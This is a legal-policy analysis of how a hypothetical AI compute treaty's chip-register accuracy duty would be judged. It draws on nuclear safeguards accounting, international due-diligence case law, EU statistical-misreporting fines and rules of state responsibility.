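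State A could also argue that "updated and accurate" means faithful to the latest records. The treaty does not expressly require the first register, due within 120 days, to be "accurate". State A's reading would protect a ministry that had copied the operator's database perfectly. But it would also make the register useless as a check on that database, so it fits badly with an article that provides for inspectors to verify inventories.

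### Proposals from 2026

Newer publications have not replaced this text. The conference version by Scher and colleagues, published in July 2026, refers readers to the original appendices for the articles. MIRI's summary from May keeps the same thresholds and sketches a route towards the agreement, in which the United States and China would track hardware domestically at an early stage and later "periodically disclose information" about the hardware of their most consequential AI systems. A treaty with that wording would require a government to disclose something at intervals, but not to provide a complete count.

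A treaty might instead cap the computing power that each party or company may own. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests that inspectors could then ask for declarations of ownership and check only that no large clusters had been left out, without monitoring what the chips do. The chips missing from State A's declaration were leased, so under an ownership cap they would count towards the lessor's total, and State A might have been right to leave them out.

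In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari give declarations a smaller role. They analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties and propose a permanent monitoring network that would use data such as electricity use and chip exports. Anomalies in computing use would trigger inspections automatically, because states are often reluctant to accuse a party that has a powerful ally. State A's discrepancy might then be discovered without anyone accusing it. The parties would still have to decide in advance how large a gap counts as an anomaly.

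### What the figures have to match

An obligation of result needs a defined result. Nuclear accounting is a useful guide because its rules specify many of the details that the compute draft leaves open. The IAEA set out those rules in *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (INFCIRC/153, 1972), its model for safeguards agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

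A register first needs a reference date, the day on which its figures are supposed to be true. Under paragraph 62 of the nuclear model, a state's initial report describes the situation on the last day of the month in which the agreement enters into force, and the state has 30 days after that to send it. The compute draft sets only a filing deadline. If State A's operator counted on 1 March, the 2,200 chips arrived on 15 March and the ministry filed on 28 March, the register was accurate on the day of the count but not on the day of filing. The applicable definitions need a date too, because in an emergency the head of the Coalition Technical Body can lower the size at which a cluster is covered with immediate effect, which could make a complete register incomplete the same day.

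The draft defines an H100-equivalent as 990 trillion operations per second in a standard 16-bit number format, so a chip half as fast counts as half. This unit works well for thresholds but less well for an inventory, because inspectors in a data hall count physical chips, and 1,000 H100-equivalents could be 1,000 fast chips or 2,000 slower ones. Nuclear accounting uses separate units for the two purposes. States record plutonium in grams, while a weighted unit called the "effective kilogram" helps determine, among other things, how often inspectors visit. A compute register could likewise list physical chips by model and use H100-equivalents only to decide which sites it covers. The draft's list of required details is compatible with this approach but does not specify the unit for "quantity".

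Leased chips almost certainly count under the draft, because Article V(1) applies to all clusters within a party's jurisdiction, whoever owns them. State A could still argue that a foreign lessor's hardware is not its own, because the register covers the parties' own clusters ("their CCCs"). The nuclear model prevents this argument by basing coverage on territory, jurisdiction or control, not ownership. Under paragraph 41 of the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements*, the resulting inventory includes material "irrespective of its origin". A compute treaty could easily add "regardless of ownership".

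Under the draft, broken chips count as working chips until the Coalition Technical Body has arranged certification of their destruction. This rule would surprise many operators, and a company that deleted dead hardware from its database would make the register wrong. Without it, a state could write chips off on paper and keep using them. South Korea, for example, had reported its dissolved fuel assembly as discarded. Under the nuclear model, too, safeguards on used-up or irrecoverable material end only when the IAEA determines that it has reached that condition.

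The draft does not specify whose register includes a shipment of chips while it is at sea, although parties must announce transfers 14 days ahead and coordinate on custody and receipt. Two honest states could therefore both list the shipment, or both omit it. Paragraph 91 of the nuclear model requires the states concerned to agree on the point at which responsibility passes, which can be no later than arrival. A country does not become responsible merely because the material crosses its territory.

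### Material unaccounted for

Nuclear accountants compare two figures. The book inventory is the last physical count, plus recorded arrivals and minus recorded removals. The physical inventory is what they find when they count or measure again. The difference is "material unaccounted for", or MUF, and DOE's *Material Unaccounted For*, a glossary entry from the US Department of Energy, gives the formula:

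MUF = (beginning inventory + increases − decreases) − ending inventory

Suppose an earlier count at State A's site had found 21,000 chips, and the operator had since recorded 4,000 arrivals and 1,000 removals. The books would show 21,000 + 4,000 − 1,000 = 24,000 chips. With 26,200 chips in the hall, the difference is 24,000 − 26,200 = −2,200, which is negative because the site holds more than its books record. In a nuclear plant, the usual concern is a positive result, which may mean that somebody has taken material away. Both results matter under a compute treaty, because surplus chips may be undeclared capacity and chips missing from the hall may be running somewhere else.

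How much MUF is acceptable depends on the form of the material. Where material comes as separate items, such as sealed fuel rods, MUF should be zero, and any other result points to a problem such as an accounting mistake. Where a plant handles powders or liquids, some MUF is normal because no scale or chemical analysis is exact. The tolerance in nuclear accounting therefore mainly reflects the limits of measurement. Chips are separate items that can simply be counted, so the analogy hurts State A's case if its lawyers use it to claim that every inventory system tolerates small discrepancies.

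The nuclear rules on measurement quality help State A more. Paragraph 55 requires the system of measurements behind a state's reports to conform to the latest international standards or be equivalent in quality. This duty concerns the method, so a state can fulfil it even if a particular figure later changes. The IAEA's *International Target Values for Measurement Uncertainties in Safeguarding Nuclear Materials* (2022) explains how the agency makes the standard specific. IAEA analysts compare what operators declared with what inspectors measured, using a database that covers more than 30 years, and outside experts then agree on the uncertainty that a typical laboratory should achieve in normal conditions. The values are goals and "do not represent regulatory requirements", so missing one is not automatically a breach.

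A new compute treaty would have no such database, so any tolerance in its first years would be a guess. The IAEA's experience is a reason to keep the tolerance out of the treaty's main text, where it would be hard to change. In the 1970s the agency set standards for how closely different kinds of plant should be able to match their records to the nuclear material they measured. It has never revised them, so they still reflect what operators could achieve then.

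The target values also separate random errors from systematic ones. In a register, a mistyped serial number is a random error, and a few of these do little harm. A database that leaves out every leased chip has a systematic error that grows with each new lease. A tolerance designed for typing mistakes should not also cover State A's missing chips, but a tolerance set only on the national total would cover both.

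### The chance of a perfect register

Even a very good register will probably contain mistakes. Suppose each of State A's 412,000 entries has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong. The probability that all of them are right is

(1 − 0.000001)^412,000 ≈ 0.66

or about 66%. The draft requires a register at least every 90 days, which means about four a year. If State A compiled each one independently, the chance that all four were perfect would be 0.66 multiplied by itself four times, or about 19%. A state with an extraordinarily low error rate would therefore still file at least one wrong register in roughly four years out of five. At one error per 100,000 entries, which would still be impressive, a single register would be perfect less than 2% of the time.

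Real errors are not independent. A ministry usually updates its last register instead of starting again, so an old mistake can persist through all four filings. This correlation raises the chance of a year without errors above 19%. Mistakes also come in batches, as when a single cause produced State A's 2,200 omissions. If all errors came in groups of that size, perfect registers would be more common, but the imperfect ones would be much less accurate. The calculation still shows that a duty of perfect accuracy, taken literally, would regularly put careful states in breach, though it does not predict how often a real state would err.

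A court might do no more than declare that a trivial breach occurred. But if nearly every party is technically in breach nearly every year, a government looking for grounds for countermeasures will usually find them, though its response would still have to be proportionate. That is a good reason to define a tolerance, but it is hard to set one that covers honest mistakes without also covering enough chips to defeat the treaty.

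### What a tolerance would permit

Even a 1% tolerance would allow 4,120 chips to be missing from a declared total of 412,000. State A's 2,200 missing chips would fall within it in every version of the example, including the one in which officials doubted the figure and filed it anyway.

The cost depends on what the missing chips could do. An H100 performs up to 990 trillion operations per second, and a training run might use 40% of that speed. The time a group of chips needs to reach the draft's limit is then

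time in seconds = 10²⁴ ÷ (number of chips × 990 × 10¹² × 0.4)

For 2,200 chips this comes to about 1.15 million seconds, or 13 days. Scher and colleagues assume faster training, with a less precise number format and 50% utilisation, so 16 chips reach 10²² operations in 7.3 days. The last column of the table scales up their figure.

| Missing chips | Share of declared total | Days to 10²⁴ at 40% utilisation | Days on the drafters' assumptions |
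|---|---|---|---|
| 325 | 0.08% | 90 | 36 |
| 2,200 | 0.53% | 13 | 5 |
| 4,120 | 1% | 7 | 3 |

A 1% tolerance would thus leave enough chips unaccounted for to complete a prohibited training run in about a week. To stop missing chips from reaching the limit between two registers 90 days apart, the parties would have to set the tolerance at around 325 chips, or 0.08% of State A's total. Under the drafters' assumptions, even that tolerance is too large.

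These figures describe what the chips could do if somebody secretly connected and used them. State A's missing chips were in a declared building that inspectors could enter, which makes secret use harder. The same number at an unknown site would be more dangerous and might go undetected. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably locate data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, and an unregistered cluster of 4,120 chips would be well below that size.

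The right tolerance also depends on the treaty's limit. If the parties prohibited only runs above 10²⁶ operations, 2,200 chips would need more than three and a half years to reach that limit, and a 1% margin would look much less reckless. A percentage chosen without reference to the limit has no clear justification. The parties would do better to start with the amount of training they are determined to prevent and calculate how many chips could do it before the next check.

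The parties can also apply the tolerance to each site, as nuclear accountants do when they calculate MUF separately for each area of a plant. One per cent of State A's declared 24,000 chips is 240, so a gap of 2,200 would exceed it. But a state could still understate every site by just under 1% and hide about 4,000 chips in all. The parties would therefore also need a tighter limit for the whole country, and neither limit should excuse an error that the government already knows about.

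### Time to correct

Under paragraph 63 of the nuclear model, a state bases its accounting reports on the data available on the reporting date and may correct them later. Each correction must identify the entry it changes, so that the original figure remains visible. If State A's treaty adopted this rule, the ministry would have a fairly strong defence in the version with forged records, because the true figure was not in the data it had. The defence would be weaker for the leased chips, because the available import records would have revealed them.

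Article V of the compute draft has no period for corrections. State A could argue that the 90-day cycle serves as one, since each new register replaces the last, but every new register must also be accurate. According to MIRI, the dispute procedure gives a party five days to respond to an inquiry. That is enough time to explain a discrepancy, but perhaps not to recount a national inventory. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes that inspectors respond to ambiguous findings in steps, first requesting clarification and then opening a focused investigation if the answer does not settle the matter.

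During a 30-day grace period, which would be reasonable for correcting accounts, 2,200 chips could reach the draft's training limit twice. If the parties want to give states time to correct the register, they should therefore require the state to report the discrepancy at once and let inspectors monitor the chips in the meantime.

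## Testing whether a state was diligent

A tolerance and a correction period will take care of many small errors. When an error falls outside them and the clause requires only reasonable steps, someone must judge whether the state took those steps. Courts have made this judgment mostly in cases about violence and pollution. The leading passage comes from a genocide case, *Bosnia and Herzegovina v. Serbia and Montenegro*, which the International Court of Justice decided in 2007. Bosnian Serb forces had killed more than 7,000 men and boys at Srebrenica in July 1995. The Court held that Serbia had not committed this genocide but had breached its duty to prevent it.

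In paragraph 430 of that judgment, the Court called prevention an obligation of conduct. A state must use all the means reasonably available to it, and judges assess its effort in light of its circumstances. The Court repeated this in paragraphs 135 to 137 of its 2025 climate opinion. An assessor can draw five questions from the passage when it is read with *Pulp Mills*, *Corfu Channel* and the 2011 seabed opinion: whether the state had rules, whether it enforced them vigilantly, what it knew or should have known, what it could have done, and how grave the risk was.

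### Rules and their enforcement

In paragraph 197 of *Pulp Mills*, the Court said that diligence requires appropriate rules and "a certain level of vigilance in their enforcement", including administrative control over private operators, for example by monitoring them. *Harm Prevention Rules Applicable to the Environment of Areas Beyond National Jurisdiction* (2025), a resolution of the Institute of International Law, adopts much the same test. The Institute is a private association of lawyers and the resolution covers only places such as the high seas, so it supports the Court's test but adds no legal authority on compute.

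A regulation that obliges State A's data centres to report their chips meets only the first half of this test. An assessor should also ask how many officials check the returns, how often they visit a site and what happens to a company that reports late or falsely. If the ministry has never penalised anybody, the operators may be honest, or the ministry may never have checked. Past audits that found mistakes are among the best evidence State A could produce, because they show that its checks work.

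### Knowledge and means

UNIDIR takes two conditions from *Corfu Channel*, the case of the mines in Albanian waters. The first is that the state knew of the potential harm, and the second is that reasonable action by the state could have prevented or reduced it. UNIDIR also describes a 2021 report by a UN group of governmental experts on cyber security. Under that report, a state counts as knowing of an attack from its territory if it is aware of the attack or another state has notified it in good faith. The experts did not expect states to monitor all activity on their networks.

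That last point applies less well to State A, because its duty is different. A state that must not knowingly tolerate cyberattacks has not promised to list the computers in its territory, whereas a state that agrees to declare its chips has undertaken to find out where they are. It therefore cannot easily rely on ignorance that came from not looking. Even in *Bosnia*, where the treaty required no reports, the Court asked what Serbia knew or should normally have known.

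To assess Serbia's means, the Court looked at how far Serbia could influence the people who committed the killings, given its links with them. It added that a state does not escape responsibility by proving that its best efforts would have failed. So if State A had skipped the audit in the version with forged records, it could not defend itself by showing that the forgeries would have fooled the auditors. The IMF's defence of inability is more lenient on this point.

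Whether effort would have worked does matter for compensation. The Court awarded Bosnia no compensation for Serbia's failure to prevent the genocide, because Bosnia had not shown with enough certainty that diligence by Serbia would have averted it.

### Why the standard rises with the risk

In paragraph 117 of the seabed opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber called due diligence a "variable concept". Measures that were once good enough may become inadequate as knowledge and technology advance, and riskier activities require a stricter standard. The factors listed by the Institute of International Law include the probability and degree of harm, scientific knowledge, available technologies, international standards and each state's resources.

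Although diligence depends on each state's circumstances, the International Court of Justice held in 2025 that judges can also identify a general standard from the overall character of the risk. It called the standard for climate risk stringent (para. 138) because the best available science had established the risk "indisputably". It also described the standard for carrying out national climate pledges as stringent.

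A lawyer cannot assume that the "stringent" standard applies to a dispute about chips, because governments have no equivalent of the scientific reports on which the Court relied, and experts still disagree about how dangerous advanced AI is. The accusing state can argue better from the treaty itself. Governments that agreed to ban training runs above a certain size have accepted that such runs are dangerous enough to ban, and State A would find it awkward to deny this after signing.

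The treaty's limit also affects how serious a given error is. With a higher limit, 2,200 missing chips would take longer to reach it, so a court could reasonably expect less of the ministry.

Risk should also affect where a ministry sends its inspectors. State A's data centre holds 24,000 of the country's 412,000 declared chips, or nearly 6%. An error of 9% there hides about 2,200 chips, whereas the same error at a university cluster of 100 hides nine. A ministry that visited both sites equally often would not be using its inspectors well.

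### How far a poor state may do less

In paragraph 136 of the 2025 opinion, the Court said that the measures required vary with each state's capabilities. It linked this to the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, under which rich states that have emitted a great deal must do more than poor ones that have emitted little. The Court described that principle as a guide to environmental law, so a party to a compute treaty could not assume that it applied to chips unless the treaty included it. The party could still point out that any test of reasonable effort takes some account of what a government can afford.

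The Seabed Disputes Chamber was warier of such allowances. It held that the responsibilities of sponsoring states apply equally to developed and developing countries unless a particular rule provides otherwise. The Chamber feared that mining companies would set up in whichever country had the weakest controls. Similarly, if a treaty required very little of countries with small ministries, a company that wanted to hide chips would have reason to put them in data centres there.

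State A would struggle to argue that it lacked resources. Its 412,000 H100s would have cost about $13 billion at the price Scher and colleagues mention. A country that hosts that much equipment can probably pay for auditors or charge the operators for them. A country with two small clusters and one overworked official could make that argument more convincingly.

### The EU's test of carelessness in reporting

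The closest judicial test of whether a state properly checked a number before filing it comes from the euro area, since none of these rulings concerned such checks. Twice a year, governments send their deficit and debt figures to Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, and EU institutions use them to supervise national budgets. Article 8 of Regulation 1173/2011 allows the Council of the EU, in which national ministers sit, to fine a state up to 0.2% of its gross domestic product for misrepresenting these figures "intentionally or by serious negligence".

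#### Spain and the Valencia accounts

Spain sent its figures on 30 March 2012. On 17 May it told Eurostat that some of its regions had spent €4.5 billion more in 2008–2011 than it had reported, including €1.9 billion in Valencia. For years, the Valencian government's audit office had approved accounts that omitted some health spending and did not record costs in the right period. Valencia's Court of Auditors, a separate body, had pointed out the irregularities every year. In July 2015 the Council fined Spain €18.93 million for serious negligence.

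Spain asked the Court of Justice of the European Union to annul the fine, but the court refused in its *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber) of 20 December 2017* (case C-521/15). The judges derived three conditions from Article 8: the state must have made a misrepresentation, the misrepresentation must concern the relevant deficit or debt data, and the state must have acted intentionally or with serious negligence.

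Spain first argued that the figures were provisional and that EU rules let states revise them. The judges answered that the rule on revisions requires a state to report any major change but gives it no immunity for the original misrepresentation. Spain also argued that the error had done no real damage to budget supervision because it had revised the figures quickly, but the judges found nothing in Article 8 that required damage.

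Spain's arguments about negligence come closest to what State A would say. Spain submitted that only one region was at fault and that the country as a whole had been diligent. In paragraph 128 the Court of Justice of the European Union replied that the seriousness of negligence depends on how far the state fell short of the care it owed "when drawing up and checking the data", not on how limited the irregularities were. State A therefore could not prove care by pointing out that its register was only 0.53% short, because even a ministry that checks nothing can make a small error.

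Spain had also cooperated with the investigation. It said it had reported the problem voluntarily, which the Commission disputed. When assessing negligence, the judges disregarded everything Spain did after the misrepresentation, and they counted its cooperation only towards a lower fine. On this approach, correcting the register would count in State A's favour when the consequences are decided, but not when deciding whether its earlier checks were diligent.

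Valencia had left out spending of €29 million for 2008, €378 million for 2009, €624 million for 2010 and €862 million for 2011, a total of €1,893 million. The Council started with 5% of that total, or €94.65 million, and reduced it by four-fifths to €18.93 million, partly because a single regional authority was responsible and the national statisticians had cooperated. Spain wanted the Council to count only the worst year, which would have cut the fine to €8.62 million. The judges rejected this because such a fine would neither reflect how long the misrepresentation had lasted nor deter others.

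#### Austria and the Salzburg accounts

The second fine was more directly a penalty for weak controls. The budget unit of the regional government office in Salzburg had misrepresented and concealed financial transactions, some of which involved losses on derivatives. As a result, Austria reported wrong debt figures for 2008–2012. In *Council Implementing Decision (EU) 2018/818*, the Council of the European Union (2018) adopted the Commission's finding that Salzburg's state government, state office and court of audit had been seriously negligent. They had not ensured proper controls on how officials compiled and reported the accounts, which made the concealment easier.

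Austria's national statistics office had known since at least 6 December 2012 that the accounts might be wrong, but told Eurostat only on 10 October 2013. Austria sent incorrect data in March and September 2013, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2017)93* (2017). The Commission found that the statistics office could and should have warned Eurostat sooner "under the principle of due diligence", but did not conclude that Austria had misrepresented its debt intentionally.

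The misreporting came to €1,192 million, so the starting amount was €59.6 million. This was reduced for several reasons, including that the misreporting had a limited effect on Austria's total debt, the negligent bodies had not acted in concert, and they had cooperated with investigators. The statistics office's delay counted against Austria, but less heavily because the transactions were complex. The Commission recommended €29.8 million, and the Council of the European Union imposed €26.82 million. ANSA's *EU* (2018) describes this as the second fine of its kind, after Spain's.

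Salzburg resembles State A's example, since in both cases people hid the truth from those who had to report it. But in Salzburg public officials hid it and the controls were poor, whereas State A's operator is a private company whose forged records passed a competent audit. The Austrian decision shows that deception does not excuse a government whose own negligence made the deception easier. It gives less guidance on a government that was deceived despite checking properly.

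#### Changes to the EU rule

The EU has been revising the regulation, and in December 2025 the governments agreed their negotiating position in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025). The recitals keep the aim of deterring misrepresentation, "whether intentional or due to serious negligence". The text would remove the Commission's power to make further detailed rules on these penalties, which it used in 2012 to set the 5% formula.

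The European Parliament approved a provisional deal with the Council on 6 October 2026 by 450 votes to 135, as Votemap's *Anpassning av äldre förordningar om EU:s ekonomiska styrning till reformen från 2024* records. The Council still had to adopt it formally. The governments' position would keep the test of carelessness as the judges interpreted it in 2017, but anyone relying on Article 8 should check which version was in force when the state filed its figures.

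The EU rule is also a limited model because it binds only EU members and requires at least "serious negligence" for a fine. A compute treaty that required all reasonable steps could make ordinary carelessness a breach, so a tribunal might find against State A on facts that would not justify a fine under the EU rule.

### When the system is careless but the figures are right

Suppose State A's ministry checks nothing, copies whatever operators send it and files a fully accurate register by luck. In paragraph 431 of *Bosnia*, the Court held that a state breaches the duty to prevent genocide only if genocide takes place, a rule it took from article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility. The duty to act begins earlier, when the state learns of a serious risk or should normally have learned of it, but a state that does nothing is not responsible if no genocide follows.

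On that approach the lucky ministry has committed no breach. The EU's rule on fines gives the same result. Spain complained that the Council was punishing it for accounts that predated the regulation, which came into force in December 2011. The Court of Justice of the European Union answered that the infringement was the misrepresentation Spain made on 30 March 2012. Valencia's bookkeeping had been poor for years, but it could lead to a fine only once Spain had filed wrong figures under the regulation.

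A state can breach other duties even without proof of harm or of a wrong total. In 2015 the International Court of Justice found that Costa Rica had breached its duty to assess the environmental impact of a road beside the San Juan River, although Nicaragua had not proved that the road caused it significant harm. The IAEA's model safeguards agreement requires each state to establish and maintain a system of accounting for nuclear material, and the Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to have a national system for estimating emissions. In 2008 the Protocol's enforcement branch found Greece in non-compliance because the Greek system fell short of the guidelines, a finding that did not depend on any particular total being wrong. The branch suspended Greece from emissions trading for several months.

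These examples do not contradict *Bosnia*, because the duties are different. A state can breach a duty to prevent false entries only if there is a false entry, but it breaches a duty to run an audit programme if it has no programme, even if its figures are accurate.

The familiar clause "Each party shall take all reasonable steps to ensure that its register is accurate" could belong to either group. State A would argue that the steps serve only to prevent an inaccurate register, so there is no breach if the register is accurate. The accusing state would reply that the clause requires State A to take steps and State A took none. The accusing state's argument seems stronger, because the clause describes something the party must do. Even so, a tribunal would probably only declare the breach, as in *Pulp Mills*.

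Poor checks matter in practice even when a ministry's register happens to be accurate, because its next one may be wrong. If negotiators want to be able to complain about poor checks before an error occurs, they should not rely on a duty of prevention, which a state breaches only when the error occurs.

### Who has to prove what

The state that alleges carelessness normally has to prove it. Argentina failed to do so in *Pulp Mills*, where the Court found no conclusive evidence that Uruguay had lacked diligence in protecting the river. Carelessness in keeping a compute register is hard to prove because the evidence consists of a foreign ministry's emails and audit files.

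The Court faced a similar difficulty in *Corfu Channel*. Two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters in October 1946, and Britain could not show who had laid them. The Court held that Albania's control of its territory did not by itself prove that Albania knew about the mines, and did not shift the burden of proof. But because that control kept Britain from obtaining direct evidence, the Court allowed Britain to rely more freely on inferences. The Court inferred that Albania knew about the mines because it had kept a close watch on the channel and naval experts concluded that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying them.

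The inferences had to leave no room for reasonable doubt, but in *Bosnia* the Court required more certainty for more serious allegations. A claim that a ministry was careless should therefore need less proof than a claim that it lied, and an accusing state with weak evidence would be sensible to allege only carelessness.

Under *Corfu Channel*, the accused state may also have to explain what happened on its territory, and it cannot simply reply that it does not know. It may even have to give some account of the inquiries it made. The Court applied a related idea in *Diallo* (2010), about a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had detained and expelled. Guinea did not have to prove that officials had omitted the required procedures, because a public authority that followed them can usually show this with documents.

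The accusing state would start with the inspectors' count of 26,200 and then identify a check that State A could have run, such as a comparison with import records. State A should be able to answer with dated documents. If it withholds them on grounds of secrecy, the result is less predictable. Britain withheld certain naval orders in *Corfu Channel*, and the Court declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal. A tribunal would have a stronger basis for drawing one if the treaty required the parties to keep records of their checks and show them to inspectors.

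A state can also show diligence by pointing to agreed standards. In its 2025 opinion, the Court regarded compliance with the climate treaties as a sign that a state substantially meets its general duties to cooperate and to prevent climate harm. It expected states outside those treaties to show that their own policies are good enough. By analogy, if the parties to a compute treaty adopted a counting manual, a ministry that followed it would have a good initial defense against a claim of carelessness, while a ministry that used its own method would have to do more to justify it.

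### The checks a diligent ministry would run

The most useful checks compare the operator's return with records the operator did not write. Customs records show how many chips entered the country, and manufacturers' and distributors' sales records show where they were meant to go. Leased chips may appear in these records under their owner's name, so the ministry should match deliveries to buildings as well as to owners.

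Site audits can go in two directions, and the difference matters for State A. An auditor who picks serial numbers from the register and looks for those chips in the hall will discover chips that do not exist or have left. The same auditor will never discover a chip missing from the register. To find omissions, the auditor has to pick chips in the hall and look for them in the register. In State A's hall, 2,200 of the 26,200 chips were unlisted, or about 8.4%. If an auditor picked 50 chips at random, the probability of finding at least one unlisted chip would be

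1 − (1 − 0.084)^50 ≈ 0.99

or about 99%. One afternoon's work would very probably have shown that something was wrong, though it would have taken a longer count to establish how much.

Power use is a weaker check for a gap of this size. Suppose each H100, with its share of the servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts at full load. A hall with 24,000 chips at full load would draw 33.6 megawatts. If power use falls in proportion to workload, 26,200 chips at about 92% load would draw the same amount. Electricity records could reveal an entire undeclared data centre but would not reliably distinguish State A's true figure from its declared one.

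| Check | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Import and sales records | Chips delivered to a site but absent from the operator's return | Smuggled chips, and moves between sites |
| Audit from the register to the hall | Listed chips that are not there | Every unlisted chip |
| Audit from the hall to the register | Unlisted chips | Chips in rooms the auditor does not see, or with copied serial numbers |
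| Power use | Large undeclared sites | A gap of a few per cent at a declared site |
| Penalties for false returns | Nothing directly, but they give operators a reason to check and to be honest | Mistakes the operator has not noticed |

A reasonable ministry might not run every check at every site each quarter. But at a site with 24,000 chips, it is hard to justify skipping both the comparison with import records and the audit that traces chips in the hall to the register.

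### How State A would fare

In the version where the operator's database omitted leased chips, State A would probably fail the test. The government already held the import records, comparing them with the operator's figures would have taken little effort, and the site was one of those where a mistake mattered most. The ministry did not know about the gap, but it should have. State A's best defence would be that it had followed an agreed counting manual that did not require the comparison. Without such a manual, it would have to persuade a tribunal that a reasonable ministry would not have consulted its own customs service.

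State A was probably diligent in the case of the forged records. It commissioned a competent audit before filing, and *Bosnia* does not require success. The accusing state would ask whether the auditors had inspected the hall as well as the documents, and whether earlier warnings should have made them suspicious, as the annual reports in Valencia should have alerted Spain. It could also argue that a risk this grave required a different kind of audit, however well the paper records were checked. That argument would be much stronger if the same thing happened again, because an audit that relies on the same records is no longer diligent once State A knows that an operator can forge them well enough to deceive its auditors.

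The officials who doubted the operator's figure and filed it anyway are in the worst position. The ministry knew of the risk and could have sent somebody to count, asked the operator to explain or told the other parties that the figure was uncertain. A tribunal would not need to decide which checks a reasonable ministry runs, because this one ignored its own doubts. Carelessness would still be easier to prove than deceit. Austria's statistics office had known for months that Salzburg's accounts might be wrong, yet the Commission called the misrepresentation negligent, not intentional. If State A's officials had been certain that the figure was false, filing it would have been deceit.

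Only State A's own files can distinguish the three versions. A ministry that was deceived despite a careful audit, but kept no record of it, might find it hard to show that it had carried out an audit at all.

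## When the wrong figure came from a company

In every version of the example, State A's ministry took its figure for the data centre from the private company that runs it. The company kept a bad record of its chips, and the ministry filed a register that relied on that record. These are separate acts, and in most disputes only the ministry's filing or its supervision of the company can put State A in breach. If the other parties complain, officials will be tempted to reply that the mistake was the company's, but that reply confuses the two acts.

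### The record and the filing

The ministry is an organ of the state, so its filing is an act of State A. The International Court of Justice called this rule well established in paragraph 427 of its 2025 climate opinion. If the treaty requires an accurate register, the accusing state needs to show only that the ministry filed an inaccurate one, regardless of who made the error.

State A could plead force majeure only if an event had made performance materially impossible, but the ministry could have sent people to count the chips.

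If the treaty requires only reasonable steps, the accusing state has to show that State A's own supervision was at fault, because the wrong figure is not in itself a breach. Some governments argued before the Court that greenhouse gas emissions by private companies are not attributable to states. In paragraph 428 the Court answered that states must regulate private actors as a matter of due diligence, and that a state is responsible for its own failure to do so. The question of attributing the companies' conduct to the state then "does not arise". State A therefore gains nothing by proving that its operator is private, and the accusing state does not have to prove that the operator acted for the government.

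In this passage, the Court was explaining how a state can breach a duty of diligence when private companies do the physical harm. State A's lawyers might argue that it also makes a state responsible for company data only when the state has regulated the company badly. That reading goes further than the Court did, because the Court was not discussing a document that the government itself compiles and signs.

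### When the company's conduct is the state's own

The filing is State A's own act, so the accusing state often does not need to attribute the operator's conduct to State A as well. Attribution matters most when the treaty requires only that State A take care. If the operator counts as part of the state, its carelessness or dishonesty is State A's own, and State A cannot claim that somebody else deceived it.

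The Articles on State Responsibility attribute a company's conduct to the state in several situations. Article 4 covers any body that has the status of a state organ under domestic law. Article 5 covers companies and other bodies that the law empowers to exercise "elements of governmental authority", if they were using that authority at the time. Article 8 covers people who act on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Under article 11, a state can also make private conduct its own by later acknowledging and adopting it.

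Suppose State A's government owned all the shares in the operator. The International Law Commission explained in its commentary that ownership alone is not enough, because the law treats a company as separate from its shareholders. The accusing state would have to show that State A directed or controlled the particular conduct in question. Article 8 would apply if the ministry had used its shareholding to make the operator leave out the leased chips, but probably not if it had only appointed the board and approved the annual budget. The International Court of Justice took a similarly narrow view in *Bosnia*, where it asked whether Serbia had given instructions for, or had effective control over, the operations in which the crimes occurred.

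A company that files for the state is a different case. Suppose State A passed a law under which large operators send their entries straight to the treaty's inspectors, and those entries count as the national declaration. Making a treaty declaration is a government function, so the operator's filing would probably be an act of State A under article 5. The Commission's commentary gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The company's use of those powers is an act of the state, but its ticket sales and purchases of rolling stock are not. The operator's filing is like the use of police powers, while buying servers is like buying rolling stock. The operator's asset database is harder to classify, but a tribunal would be more likely to treat it as part of the public function if the law had made the operator's count the official one.

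Most operators would not be exercising public power. A company that has to report its chips to a ministry is obeying the law, as a taxpayer does by filing a return.

Direct filing would save the ministry work but considerably increase State A's legal exposure. Under article 7, a body with public powers still acts for the state when it exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions, as long as it is acting in its official capacity. If an operator with such powers forged its entries, the forgery would be State A's own act, even if the ministry had audited the entries competently.

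The accusing state might also argue that, under article 11, State A adopted the operator's bookkeeping when it filed the operator's figure. This argument would add little, because officials who did not know about the forgery can hardly have acknowledged it as their own. The figure became State A's declaration when it was filed, but the forgery did not become State A's act. The argument would be stronger if the inspectors showed the ministry that the records were forged and the government kept defending them.

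### What the seabed opinion adds

In its 2011 opinion, the Seabed Disputes Chamber concluded that a mining contractor is liable for damage caused by its own wrongful acts. The sponsoring state is liable only if it failed in its own duties and this failure caused the damage, and the Chamber refused to presume the causal link. A state that has taken all necessary and appropriate measures to secure the contractor's compliance is not liable, however serious the damage.

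Those measures must include laws, regulations and administrative action. The Chamber did not accept that a state could meet its obligations solely through a contract with the company. By the same reasoning, State A could not prove its diligence by producing an agreement in which the operator had promised to report accurately.

If the contractor cannot pay in full and the state was diligent, the opinion leaves the victims to bear the rest of the loss. The Chamber recognised this but declined to make the state liable for the remainder. It suggested that the International Seabed Authority, which administers mining in the area, might consider setting up a trust fund.

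The Chamber concluded that a diligent state owes nothing because the treaty it was interpreting expressly exempts such a state from liability for damage caused by its contractor. State A would need a similar exemption in its own treaty to rely on that conclusion. The Chamber was deciding who pays for a contractor's damage, whereas State A's partners are complaining about a document that State A filed. Even if the Chamber's reasoning protected State A from having to pay, the register would still be inaccurate.

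The gap would probably be wider under a compute treaty. A seabed contractor has a contract with the Authority and answers to it directly. A data-centre operator would ordinarily have no legal relationship with the other parties to a compute treaty, so a government misled by a forged record might have nobody to pursue except State A. This gives parties a reason to want a strict duty to declare, which would at least leave one state responsible for the figure. A state that hosts many private data centres could object that it should not have to insure other states against fraud by companies. That is a fair objection to having to pay, but a less fair one to having to admit that the figure was wrong and correct it.

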